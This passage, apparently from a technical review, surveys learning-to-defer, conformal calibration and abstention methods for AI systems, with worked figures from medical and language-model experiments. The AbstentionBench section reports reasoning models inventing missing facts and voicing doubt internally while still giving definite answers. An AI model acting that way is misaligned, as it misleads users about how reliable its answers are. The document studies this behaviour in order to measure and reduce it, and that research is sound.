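The algorithm gives each policy a weight and proposes an action from a policy drawn according to the weights. In a small random share of rounds, it consults the expert and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree. It also consults the expert whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning it has no stored example of the expert taking that action on a similar input. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one, since an action that was right for a similar input can't be much riskier for the current one. Like a "knows what it knows" learner, this agent asks for help when past answers don't determine what to do, but it accepts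 a small risk of error.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, later generalised the algorithm. Their settings show how the total risk can shrink even though the number of mistakes grows. For inputs described by one number, with *L* = 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are of this size:

| Rounds | Share with a query | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
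|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

The familiarity threshold depends on the length of the run. An agent that doesn't know the length can start with a guess and double that guess whenever the run turns out to be longer.

The bound on the query share also becomes impractical when each input has many measurements. For *n* measurements, it falls like *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, so reaching 10% takes about 10,000 rounds if *n* is 1 and about 10<sup>22</sup> if *n* is 10. The expert has to cover the space of possible inputs with examples, and that space grows exponentially with its dimension. An initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number the expert must provide, but the theorem doesn't include one.

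The guarantee is also relative to the expert. If the expert has a 99.99% chance of getting through each round safely, it has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds safely, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available expert is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

The result depends heavily on local generalisation. Without it, the smallest departure from the expert's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes at all. This is impossible even for smooth inputs and a class with finite VC dimension.

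### Earning reward where errors are final

An agent usually has work to do besides avoiding disaster. The 2025 paper extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent may enter states from which it can never return, and nobody resets it.

Two untried actions are enough to show the difficulty. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Many earlier theorems assume the problem away by making every error recoverable. Others compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states that the agent has reached. An agent stuck in the bad state then counts as a success, because every action there is equally poor. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two separate runs from the same starting state, the agent's and the expert's:

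$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^{\text{expert}},\pi(s_t^{\text{expert}}))-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the good state pays 1 a step and the bad one 0, the stuck agent's regret is *T* − 1.

They prove that the algorithm described above also works here unchanged. The proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the expert and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states reached. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every admissible payoff function, including those that describe the chance of moving to a different state than the expert would. When the catastrophe model adds risks instead of multiplying chances, the regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the total regret in that model. If that total is 1%, the agent loses about 1% of the largest possible reward. As *T* grows, the total tends to zero,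 and so does the average loss per step.

The expert must follow one fixed policy from the known class and answer every query before the agent acts. The policy need not be the best one, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the expert. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy had proved a stronger result for a finite number of states. In that setting, the agent can approach the best possible reward if the expert takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

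Knowledge must again carry over between similar states, so the expert's action from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the state would have to place the two far apart. The agent doesn't need the full description, but it must measure distances to past examples without error. In practice this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist, and the researchers say the algorithm is not ready for use.

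### Calibrating on whole tasks

Conformal prediction requires a strong assumption about future tasks instead of a class of policies and a measure of similarity. In KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues, a robot asks a person whenever more than one action passes a threshold. KnowNo sets this threshold using the lowest score among the correct actions in each example task.

The choice of the minimum is what lifts the guarantee from a step to a task. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the model's score for the correct action at step *t*, and *q* the threshold. Then

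$$\min_t s_t\ge q\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_t\ge q\ \text{ for every } t$$

The left side concerns the whole task, and the robot can check scores against the same *q* one step at a time, without knowing what happens later.

One gap remains because the example tasks contain only situations that follow from correct actions, and a robot that errs will meet others. Ren and colleagues close this gap by following a task step by step. As long as the options include the correct action, either the robot takes it or a person selects it, so the next situation is still of the kind in the examples. The robot can reach another kind of situation only if the options omit the correct action. The chance of such an omission anywhere in the task is at most the permitted failure rate. The theorem already counts a task with such an omission as failed, so it limits how often tasks fail but not how much damage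 a failed task does.

Since a robot owner has only one set of example tasks, the researchers also allow for the possibility that the set is unrepresentative by chance. With 400 examples, promising a 75% success rate with 99% confidence requires setting the threshold for a success rate of about 80%.

They tested this target on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items by a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. The results matched the target almost exactly. In 50 trials, 76% of the plans were correct and the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, so it seldom finished a task alone. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked in 72% of steps and in every trial.

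The theorem assumes that future tasks come independently from the same distribution of surroundings, instructions and goals as the examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a very different one. The text given to the model must also describe the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. The person must always help correctly. When several actions are acceptable, this means choosing the acceptable one that the model scored highest, because calibration used that choice.

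*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) removes the assumption about execution. Its robot samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and has a vision-language model judge which outcome fits the instruction, with "none of the above" always among the choices. If several choices pass the threshold, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to intervene and then trains on the correction. Calibration again uses the lowest score over a whole sequence. But training on corrections changes the robot after calibration, so the guarantee doesn't automatically hold with the old threshold.

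Calibrating on whole tasks requires every step's scores on the same examples, which a company that assembles an agent from different suppliers' parts may not have. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of an attack. The safe approach is to divide the permitted failure rate between the stages, such as 5% each for a total of 10%, but this wastes some of the allowance if both stages tend to fail on the same traffic. Auditing the two stages together tightened the bound by 13.7%, but a certificate assembled from separate records of the stages tightened it by only 0.6%.

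Li's sets contained the right labels at both stages 92.7% of the time on average over 12 configurations, against a target of 90%. When Li applied a calibrated classifier to traffic from a different dataset, the sets missed the right label every time, even in a case where the classifier's top guess was right for 78% of the traffic. The scores had fallen below the old threshold, leaving between 96% and 100% of the sets empty. An operator could notice the empty sets without knowing any correct labels and stop relying on the guarantee.

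Two methods deal with agents whose own behaviour invalidates the calibration. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adjusts the threshold during training. Its prediction sets contain the right answer at the intended rate only in the long run, and only if the agent's policy converges. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025), a robot simulates how pedestrians would react to its new plan and recomputes its safety margins from the simulation, so the margins are only as reliable as the simulation.

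Another option is to select from complete attempts at a task. For web tasks, *Conf-Gen* (2026) selects enough attempts that, with a chosen probability, at least one succeeds as judged by a language model. If the attempts take place in a simulated environment, a failed hotel booking has no real consequences. But the guarantee doesn't identify the successful attempt, so somebody still has to pick it.

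### An expert with a queue

All these theorems assume that help arrives at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* instead gives the system experts who are always right but take time. Let *h* be the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, *c<sub>e</sub>* the cost of an error and *b* the number of cases already waiting. The best rule is to defer when

$$c_e(1-h)>M_t(b)$$

The left side is the expected loss from letting the model answer. *M<sub>t</sub>*(*b*) is the total loss from deferring, which is the expert's fee plus the extra waiting that one more case causes for itself and for later cases.

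In the paper's experiments an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds, so a case takes 1/0.35, or about 2.9, rounds on average. In the last round no later cases can suffer, and the price of deferring works out at

$$M(b)=0.25+0.03\Big(\frac{b+1}{0.35}-1\Big)$$

| Cases already waiting | Price of deferring | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
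|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |

If the model is 60% accurate on a case, the system should defer when at most one other case is waiting and otherwise let the model answer. With three waiting, it should let the model answer even at 50% accuracy. In earlier rounds, the accuracy required to let the model answer never exceeds 69%, because a deferred case may also delay later ones.

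Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful an error is. If the penalty for an error were 100 instead of 1, the last-round threshold with three cases waiting would be 99.4%. But the queue has a maximum length, eight in the experiments, and once it is full the model has to answer however unsure it is. Waymo's remote staff have faced this kind of overload.

The system doesn't have *h* at first and can estimate it only from deferred cases, which the expert reviews. If it relies on the average accuracy so far, its estimate can therefore stay too high permanently. When the model happens to get its first few reviewed answers right, the system stops deferring such cases and gets no more reviews that could correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm instead uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. Its extra loss compared with the best rule grows at most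 like the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

The researchers measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On medical exam questions, one small model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 agreed. A system that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had at least 20 times the excess cost of the best learning algorithm tested.

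### Correcting the expert's answer

The agent in the Plaut papers copies the expert, including the expert's mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inaccurate expert can still be useful if the errors are predictable. Its example is a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high.

Suppose the expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors that have a variance of 1. Their mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. If a query adds a penalty of 1 and the agent's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4, using the expert's forecast unchanged gives a total loss of 11, which is worse than 4. If the agent subtracts 3 degrees from the expert's forecast, the total falls to 2 and the query is worthwhile.

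In each round the agent picks an expert and fixes a correction before it sees the answer. If *M* is the expert's answer and *h* now stands for the agent's own forecast, the final prediction is

$$\hat{Y}=M+\Delta(M-h)$$

The correction Δ can depend on how far the two forecasts disagree, but the agent has to decide whether an expert is worth consulting while it is still learning the correction. Early corrections can make a good expert look bad, and if the agent stops asking, the correction never improves. Montreuil and colleagues bound the total error from unfinished corrections and allow for it when estimating an expert's value. The agent's total extra loss, compared with the best choice of experts and corrections, then grows no faster than √*T* log(*T* + 1). On four test streams, the method had a lower loss than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

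The theorem assumes that the true outcome becomes known after every round and that asking for help doesn't change it. A weather forecaster meets both conditions, but a doctor often doesn't, because nobody learns how the patient would have done under another treatment.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers experts whose availability and reliability change over time. The agent learns only whether the action it chose was correct. Its total extra loss compared with the best fixed linear rule grows like *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, or √*T* under a further condition. Both results require that the sequence of cases not depend on what the agent does.

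The theorems on queues, corrections and varying experts add up the costs of errors, and no single error ends the run. They therefore relax the demands on the expert in settings where mistakes are affordable:

| Theorem | Expert's accuracy | Expert's speed | Expert's availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), avoiding catastrophe | May err, but follows one fixed policy from a known class; the agent is measured against it | Answers before the agent acts | Always |
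| Plaut and colleagues (2025), irreversible dynamics | The same | Answers before the agent acts | Always |
| Ren and colleagues, whole-task calibration | Always picks the correct option when it is offered | Answers before the next step | At every step |
| *To Defer or Not to Defer?* | Always right | Takes a random time; cases wait in a queue | Until the queue is full |
| Montreuil and colleagues, corrected answers | May err; the best correction must follow a fixed model | Answers within the round | May vary; the agent knows who is available |
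| Dang and colleagues, varying experts | May err, and reliability may drift | Answers within the round | May vary; the agent knows who is available |

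## Experiments on single decisions

Experiments can measure how close a trained system comes to the best possible choice of cases to give up. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use an ideal ordering as the standard. It is the ordering behind the oracle curve, with every case the classifier gets right ahead of every case it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy on all cases is *a*, accepting cases in this order gives, at coverage *c*, an accuracy of

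$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage. The scan classifier described earlier has 90% accuracy overall and makes 20 errors on the 700 scans it accepts, so its gap at 70% coverage is 2.9 percentage points.

### What causes the gap

Part of the gap usually remains even with a perfect confidence score. Suppose the classifier has a 99% chance of being right on each of 600 scans and a 76.5% chance on each of the other 400, which again makes 90% overall. A score that ranked the scans perfectly by these chances would accept the 600 easier scans and 100 of the harder ones. On average, 95.8% of those answers would be right, 4.2 points below the ideal. If the actual score accepts 500 easier scans and 200 harder ones, accuracy falls to 92.6%.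 The additional 3.2-point loss is ranking error, which a better ordering could remove.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes:

| Cause | What happens | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Cases that look identical have different correct labels | Repeated labelling, if the annotators are the source of the noise |
| Weak model | A better classifier would get more of the accepted cases right | A larger network, or training it to imitate a stronger one |
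| Ranking error | The score places some doubtful cases ahead of safer ones | Combining several networks, or a score that uses more features of each case |
| Small samples | The threshold and the measured accuracy depend on which cases were in the sample | More validation data |
| Imperfect training and changed conditions | The network falls short of what its design allows, or new cases differ from old ones | Better optimisation, or training for the new conditions |

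The five terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, but they are not exact shares of it because the causes interact. For example, a larger network often improves both the labels and their ranking.

Recalibration that keeps the scores in order leaves the ranking, and so the gap, unchanged. Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a slight exception. It divides the network's raw scores by a constant *T* before softmax, which can change the order of cases when there are three or more labels. Suppose the top label for one image leads a single rival by 2 points, with all other labels far behind, and the top label for another image leads two rivals by 3 points each, with all other labels again far behind. At *T* = 1 the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91. At *T* = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses the order of the images. Histogram binning gives every score within an interval the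 same value, which can do harm because the system then has to choose at random among tied cases.

Rabanser and Papernot compared four confidence scores for three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Self-adaptive training, which corrects doubtful labels while the network learns, reduced it less.

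### A rejector trained to predict errors

If better ranking helps, a designer can train a rejector to find the errors directly. *DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images. It trains three or five networks and averages their outputs. A small gating network then learns from separate validation images to predict when the averaged prediction is wrong. Its inputs are the highest average probability and the entropy of the average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. The system rejects an image when the predicted chance of an error is above a threshold.

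The paper describes the entropy as a measure of disagreement between the networks, but the formula uses only their average prediction. Five networks that all give a tumour a probability of 60% have the same entropy as five whose probabilities range from 20% to 100% but average 60%. With only two labels, the highest probability also determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information.

Across twelve collections of X-ray, CT and MRI images, DEGRE reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 68.2% compared with a standard ensemble. This does not mean 68.2% fewer errors for patients. For three brain-scan datasets, the reported percentages for ensembles of five networks convert into these counts:

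| Dataset and method | Area under the curve | Scans accepted | Errors among them | Scans left to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial haemorrhage, standard | 0.0221 | 309 | 16 | 15 |
| Intracranial haemorrhage, DEGRE | 0.0043 | 300 | 14 | 24 |
| Head CT haemorrhage, standard | 0.0334 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Head CT haemorrhage, DEGRE | 0.0089 | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Brain tumour, standard | 0.0003 | 386 | 1 | 13 |
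| Brain tumour, DEGRE | 0.0002 | 388 | 0 | 11 |

On the intracranial scans the area fell by 81%, but the number of wrong answers fell only from 16 to 14, and doctors would have had nine more scans to read. On the head CT scans the area fell by 73%, the number of wrong answers did not change, and doctors would have had three fewer scans to read. The area averages over every possible coverage, including levels at which the system would hand back most of its scans, but a hospital works at one threshold. Hong and colleagues aimed for 99% accuracy on accepted scans with 5% rejected, but on the intracranial scans they got 95.4% accuracy with 7.4% rejected.

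The curve also counts a missed haemorrhage the same as a false alarm. No clinician read the rejected scans, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the hospital as a whole would make. It does support the narrower conclusion that the gating network was usually better than plain confidence at ranking errors below correct answers.

### Groups that abstention can harm

Average performance across all patients can improve while one group does worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstaining raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but widened existing differences between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. The effect was strongest where models had learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them.

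The harm comes from confident errors. A case's margin is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right on 90% of cases in the first group and 40% in the second. If it withholds every answer with a confidence below 1, its accuracy rises to 98% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. In the second group, errors tend to have higher confidence than correct answers, so the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors. The model then answers 62% of cases in the first group and 33% in the second.

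Jones and colleagues proved that with margins distributed like this, a group's accuracy without abstention determines whether abstaining raises or lowers its accuracy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate in every group, abstaining improved accuracy in all of them. The remedy has to be applied during training, before the abstention threshold is set, and it requires knowing the groups.

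Later work offers a way to look for groups that nobody has defined. Rabanser and Papernot build on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues about multicalibration, which means being calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. If a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the classifier isn't multicalibrated. A clinic could train such a model on its patients' features and see for which patients the two models' error estimates differ, although it would still need enough records from those patients. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) instead controls language models' error within defined groups.

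### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence can stay high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a simple model predicts a disease when a blood marker is above 4.4, and its confidence grows with the distance from this cutoff. At a value of 6, it is 99% confident. If a laboratory switches units and reports the same value as 60, the model is almost 100% confident, although no patient in its training data had a value near 60.

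Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers under such changes. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, accuracy at each coverage level fell further below the ideal. The gap also grew on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. The classifiers were confident about many of their errors, so abstaining no longer left mainly easy cases.

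*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* reports the same problem for four medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models gave confident wrong answers when the researchers damaged chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, garbled the text, or paired an image with text that didn't belong to it.

A change of conditions can also lower a model's confidence. This happened with Li's security classifier, which produced empty prediction sets that could alert an operator. Confident errors give no such warning, so a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere needs its own labelled cases. It can use them to choose a new threshold and recalibrate the probabilities, but to improve how cases are ranked by confidence, it must also retrain the model or the confidence score.

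### Experts whose accuracy changes

An expert's accuracy can change during the day even if the cases are similar. If a model is 90% sure of a label and the radiologist is right on 95% of such scans in the morning but 85% by evening, the system should defer only in the morning. Ordinary learning to defer averages the expert's accuracy over the day and applies one rule throughout. Mou and colleagues tried two alternatives. One trains a separate rejector for each position in the sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, with the expert's record on recently deferred cases as an input.

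In their main test, images from CIFAR-10 arrived in sequences of 50. The experts were simulated, but their accuracy followed curves taken from three real annotators whose performance had changed during a session. The accuracy of the whole system was:

| Source of the expert's curve | One rule throughout | Separate rejector per step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
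| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern. It added 0.58 points during a sudden 15-point drop in annotator 454's accuracy.

At any given moment, a simulated expert was equally accurate on every image, whereas real annotators find some images harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the 200 answers each real annotator had given. The recurrent network still outperformed the single rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest difference could have been due to chance.

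For chest X-rays, the researchers had no comparable record, so they took the pattern of declining performance from a study of tired radiology residents and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. The time-aware systems raised AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837 for general radiology and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for emergency cases. Because the decline was exaggerated, these figures don't show how large the gain would be in a hospital.

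The system receives the expert's results only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that people lose some oversight when the model takes over more of the work.

### Questions without an answer

A language model may need to decline a question because the question has no definite answer or because the model would get it wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests the first case with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Other questions rest on false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics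 and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information that came before the final question.

One study measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have. A smaller language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The abstention rate ranged from nearly 100% on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on the rate.

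Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models' internal states encode whether a problem is solvable, so they fail at least partly because they don't act on that information.

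These results come from an earlier generation of models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose failure rates may not apply to current models. They still show that accuracy and abstention can move in opposite directions, so a model's higher score on answerable questions is weak evidence of how it handles unanswerable ones.

### Questions the model would get wrong

For questions that do have answers, a designer can train the model to decline or filter its answers afterwards without changing the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show that many comparisons of the two approaches are unfair because the models answer different shares of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to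 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%, but the first might do no better if both answered the same number.

They therefore compare methods at equal coverage and divide the improvement into two parts. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After abstention training, it has corrected a net 5 answers, and it declines 30 questions, 25 of which it used to get wrong. That leaves 10 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 14.3%. Without the 5 corrections, the risk would be 15/70, or 21.4%. The formula is

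$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the original error rate, *G*<sub>ans</sub> the net corrections as a share of the questions answered, and *G*<sub>dis</sub> the share of declined questions that the model used to get wrong. In the example these are 0.40, 5/70 and 25/30.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers, penalises errors and gives nothing for abstaining. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models got 84.3% wrong. A filter that sampled several answers from the original model and measured how much their meanings differed (semantic entropy) did just as well, at 84.6%. A filter based only on the probability of the words in the answer reached 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage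 came entirely from answering better rather than from choosing what to decline.

An alternative to TruthRL is to train a model only for accuracy and filter its answers afterwards. When the filter was a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage, and risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, the average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. But changing one threshold can adapt the filter for a clinic or a quiz game without changing the model, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

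On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy training often weakened the confidence signals that need no labelled examples, including semantic entropy. The small classifier held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who updates a model should therefore refit its filter.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and also tested on new questions. They chose a required confidence τ and scored a correct answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds τ. For the filter, they trained a copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

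On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the trained judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with the original model's calibrated confidence. These figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. None of the tested changes to reinforcement learning gave a consistent gain. One difficulty is that training compares several responses to the same question, and if all of them are answers, changing τ shifts all their rewards by the same amount. Their relative rewards stay the same, so the model gets no signal about the penalty for guessing.

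The judge transferred poorly to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. It still ranked answers better than the original confidence did, but its probabilities were too high:

| Required confidence | Highest error rate that pays | Judge's error rate on TriviaQA | Judge's error rate on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

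On NQ-Open the system would have scored better by never answering. Part of the shortfall may come from grading, which counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a stored one exactly. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses from both datasets, they found 40 correct ones marked wrong. Correcting these raised the NQ-Open score to just below zero.

A model can also benefit from checking its own answers without extra training, depending on the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking reduced a Qwen model's error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% on school science questions, compared with using the average probability of the words in the answer. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a model that shares one is likely to approve its own mistake. On those questions, self-checking reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and using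 the total probability of the answer did better, at 37.5%.

### Stored answers and assumed reviewers

Most of these experiments end when the model defers a case, or they take the expert's decision from a record or simulate it with an assumed error rate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how much can depend on the assumed error rate. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level with its finished answer, and answers below a threshold went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the AI system and reviewer together is the share of cases that end with the right answer.

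GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and no threshold short of reviewing every case met the target with the required margin. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right from wrong answers.

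No reviewer took part, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed on 90% of the cases sent to them. They report that the Sonnet 5 arrangement could meet the target with a reviewer success rate as low as 67.7%, but the GPT-5.4 arrangement needed at least 80.5%. The GPT-5.4 arrangement would therefore miss the target if clinicians succeeded on 80% of the referred cases, which is a real possibility if those cases are hard for people too.

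Replaying real people's answers, as Mou and colleagues did, is more informative because the answers reflect which cases those people found difficult. But the annotators labelled every image in their session, not just cases a model had deferred. A radiologist who receives only deferred scans sees a different mix of cases and knows that the software had low confidence in them, which may change how carefully the radiologist reads them. Stored answers can't capture that change, so measuring it requires experiments with people who receive the deferred cases.

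## Experiments on deferring in the middle of a task

A system that looks ahead should defer at better moments than one that judges each step separately. Joshi and colleagues tested this idea with Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), which they describe as the first deferral method based on reinforcement learning. More recent experiments mostly use language-model agents that can pass a difficult step to a larger model.

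### Now or one step later

SLTD starts with a fixed treatment policy trained elsewhere and with records of how clinicians treated patients at the new site. At each step, it compares letting the clinician's policy make the current choice with letting the machine's policy make it. In both cases, SLTD's own rule determines who decides at every later step, so the only difference is whether the handover happens now or is delayed by a step.

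With *V* for the value of each course from state *s* at step *t*, and *c* for the cost of the clinician's time, SLTD defers when

$$\Pr\Big(V_t^{\text{machine now}}(s)<V_t^{\text{clinician now}}(s)-c\Big)>\tau$$

The probability reflects uncertainty about how the illness responds to treatment. SLTD uses the records to compute which models of that response are plausible. It does this separately for each step because the response may change over time. It then draws a sample of the plausible models. If handing over now is better in 70 of 100 sampled models and the threshold τ is 0.5, SLTD defers.

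The value of a choice depends on later handovers, so SLTD works backwards from the last step. No decisions follow that step, so SLTD can determine in which states to defer there. It then uses the result to do the same for the step before, and continues back to the first step. The same kind of recursion solves optimal stopping problems, but here the clinician takes over for only one step and the machine can resume afterwards.

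Joshi and colleagues first tried SLTD on an artificial task of 15 steps, designed to penalize late handovers. One of its eight states gives a reward of −5, and the others each give 1. The machine's policy makes bad choices in three harmless-looking states that can lead to the penalty state. When using the clinician's time carried no penalty, SLTD deferred in those three states. A variant that compared only immediate rewards deferred in the penalty state itself, too late to avoid the loss.

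### Simulated diabetes and HIV records

The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with ten adolescent patients, and the system adjusted their insulin over 24 hours. During each run, the researchers gradually changed one patient's characteristics into another's, so a policy trained on the original patient became outdated. They also used records of 32,960 people with HIV, covering 14 years on average in steps of four to six months. HIV evolves in response to drugs, so a treatment that works now may fail later.

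The table gives the total reward under each method, with the share of steps deferred in brackets. Higher rewards are better, and only figures in the same column are comparable. The rewards do not account for the clinician's time.

| Method | Artificial task | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
| SLTD with immediate rewards only | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
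| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.4 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.7 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Machine policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |

In the first HIV study, SLTD did about as well as the expert policy while deferring to it on only a third of the steps. Its reward was slightly higher, but the error margins overlapped. In the second study, the mixture of machine and expert did clearly better than either one alone.

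The variant with immediate rewards is the clearest comparison, because it differs from SLTD only in how far it looks ahead. Mozannar and Sontag's method also learns its own treatment recommendations, so its low figures may partly reflect poor treatments rather than badly timed handovers. Looking ahead made a large difference on the artificial task and the HIV records but almost none in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a dose appear quickly.

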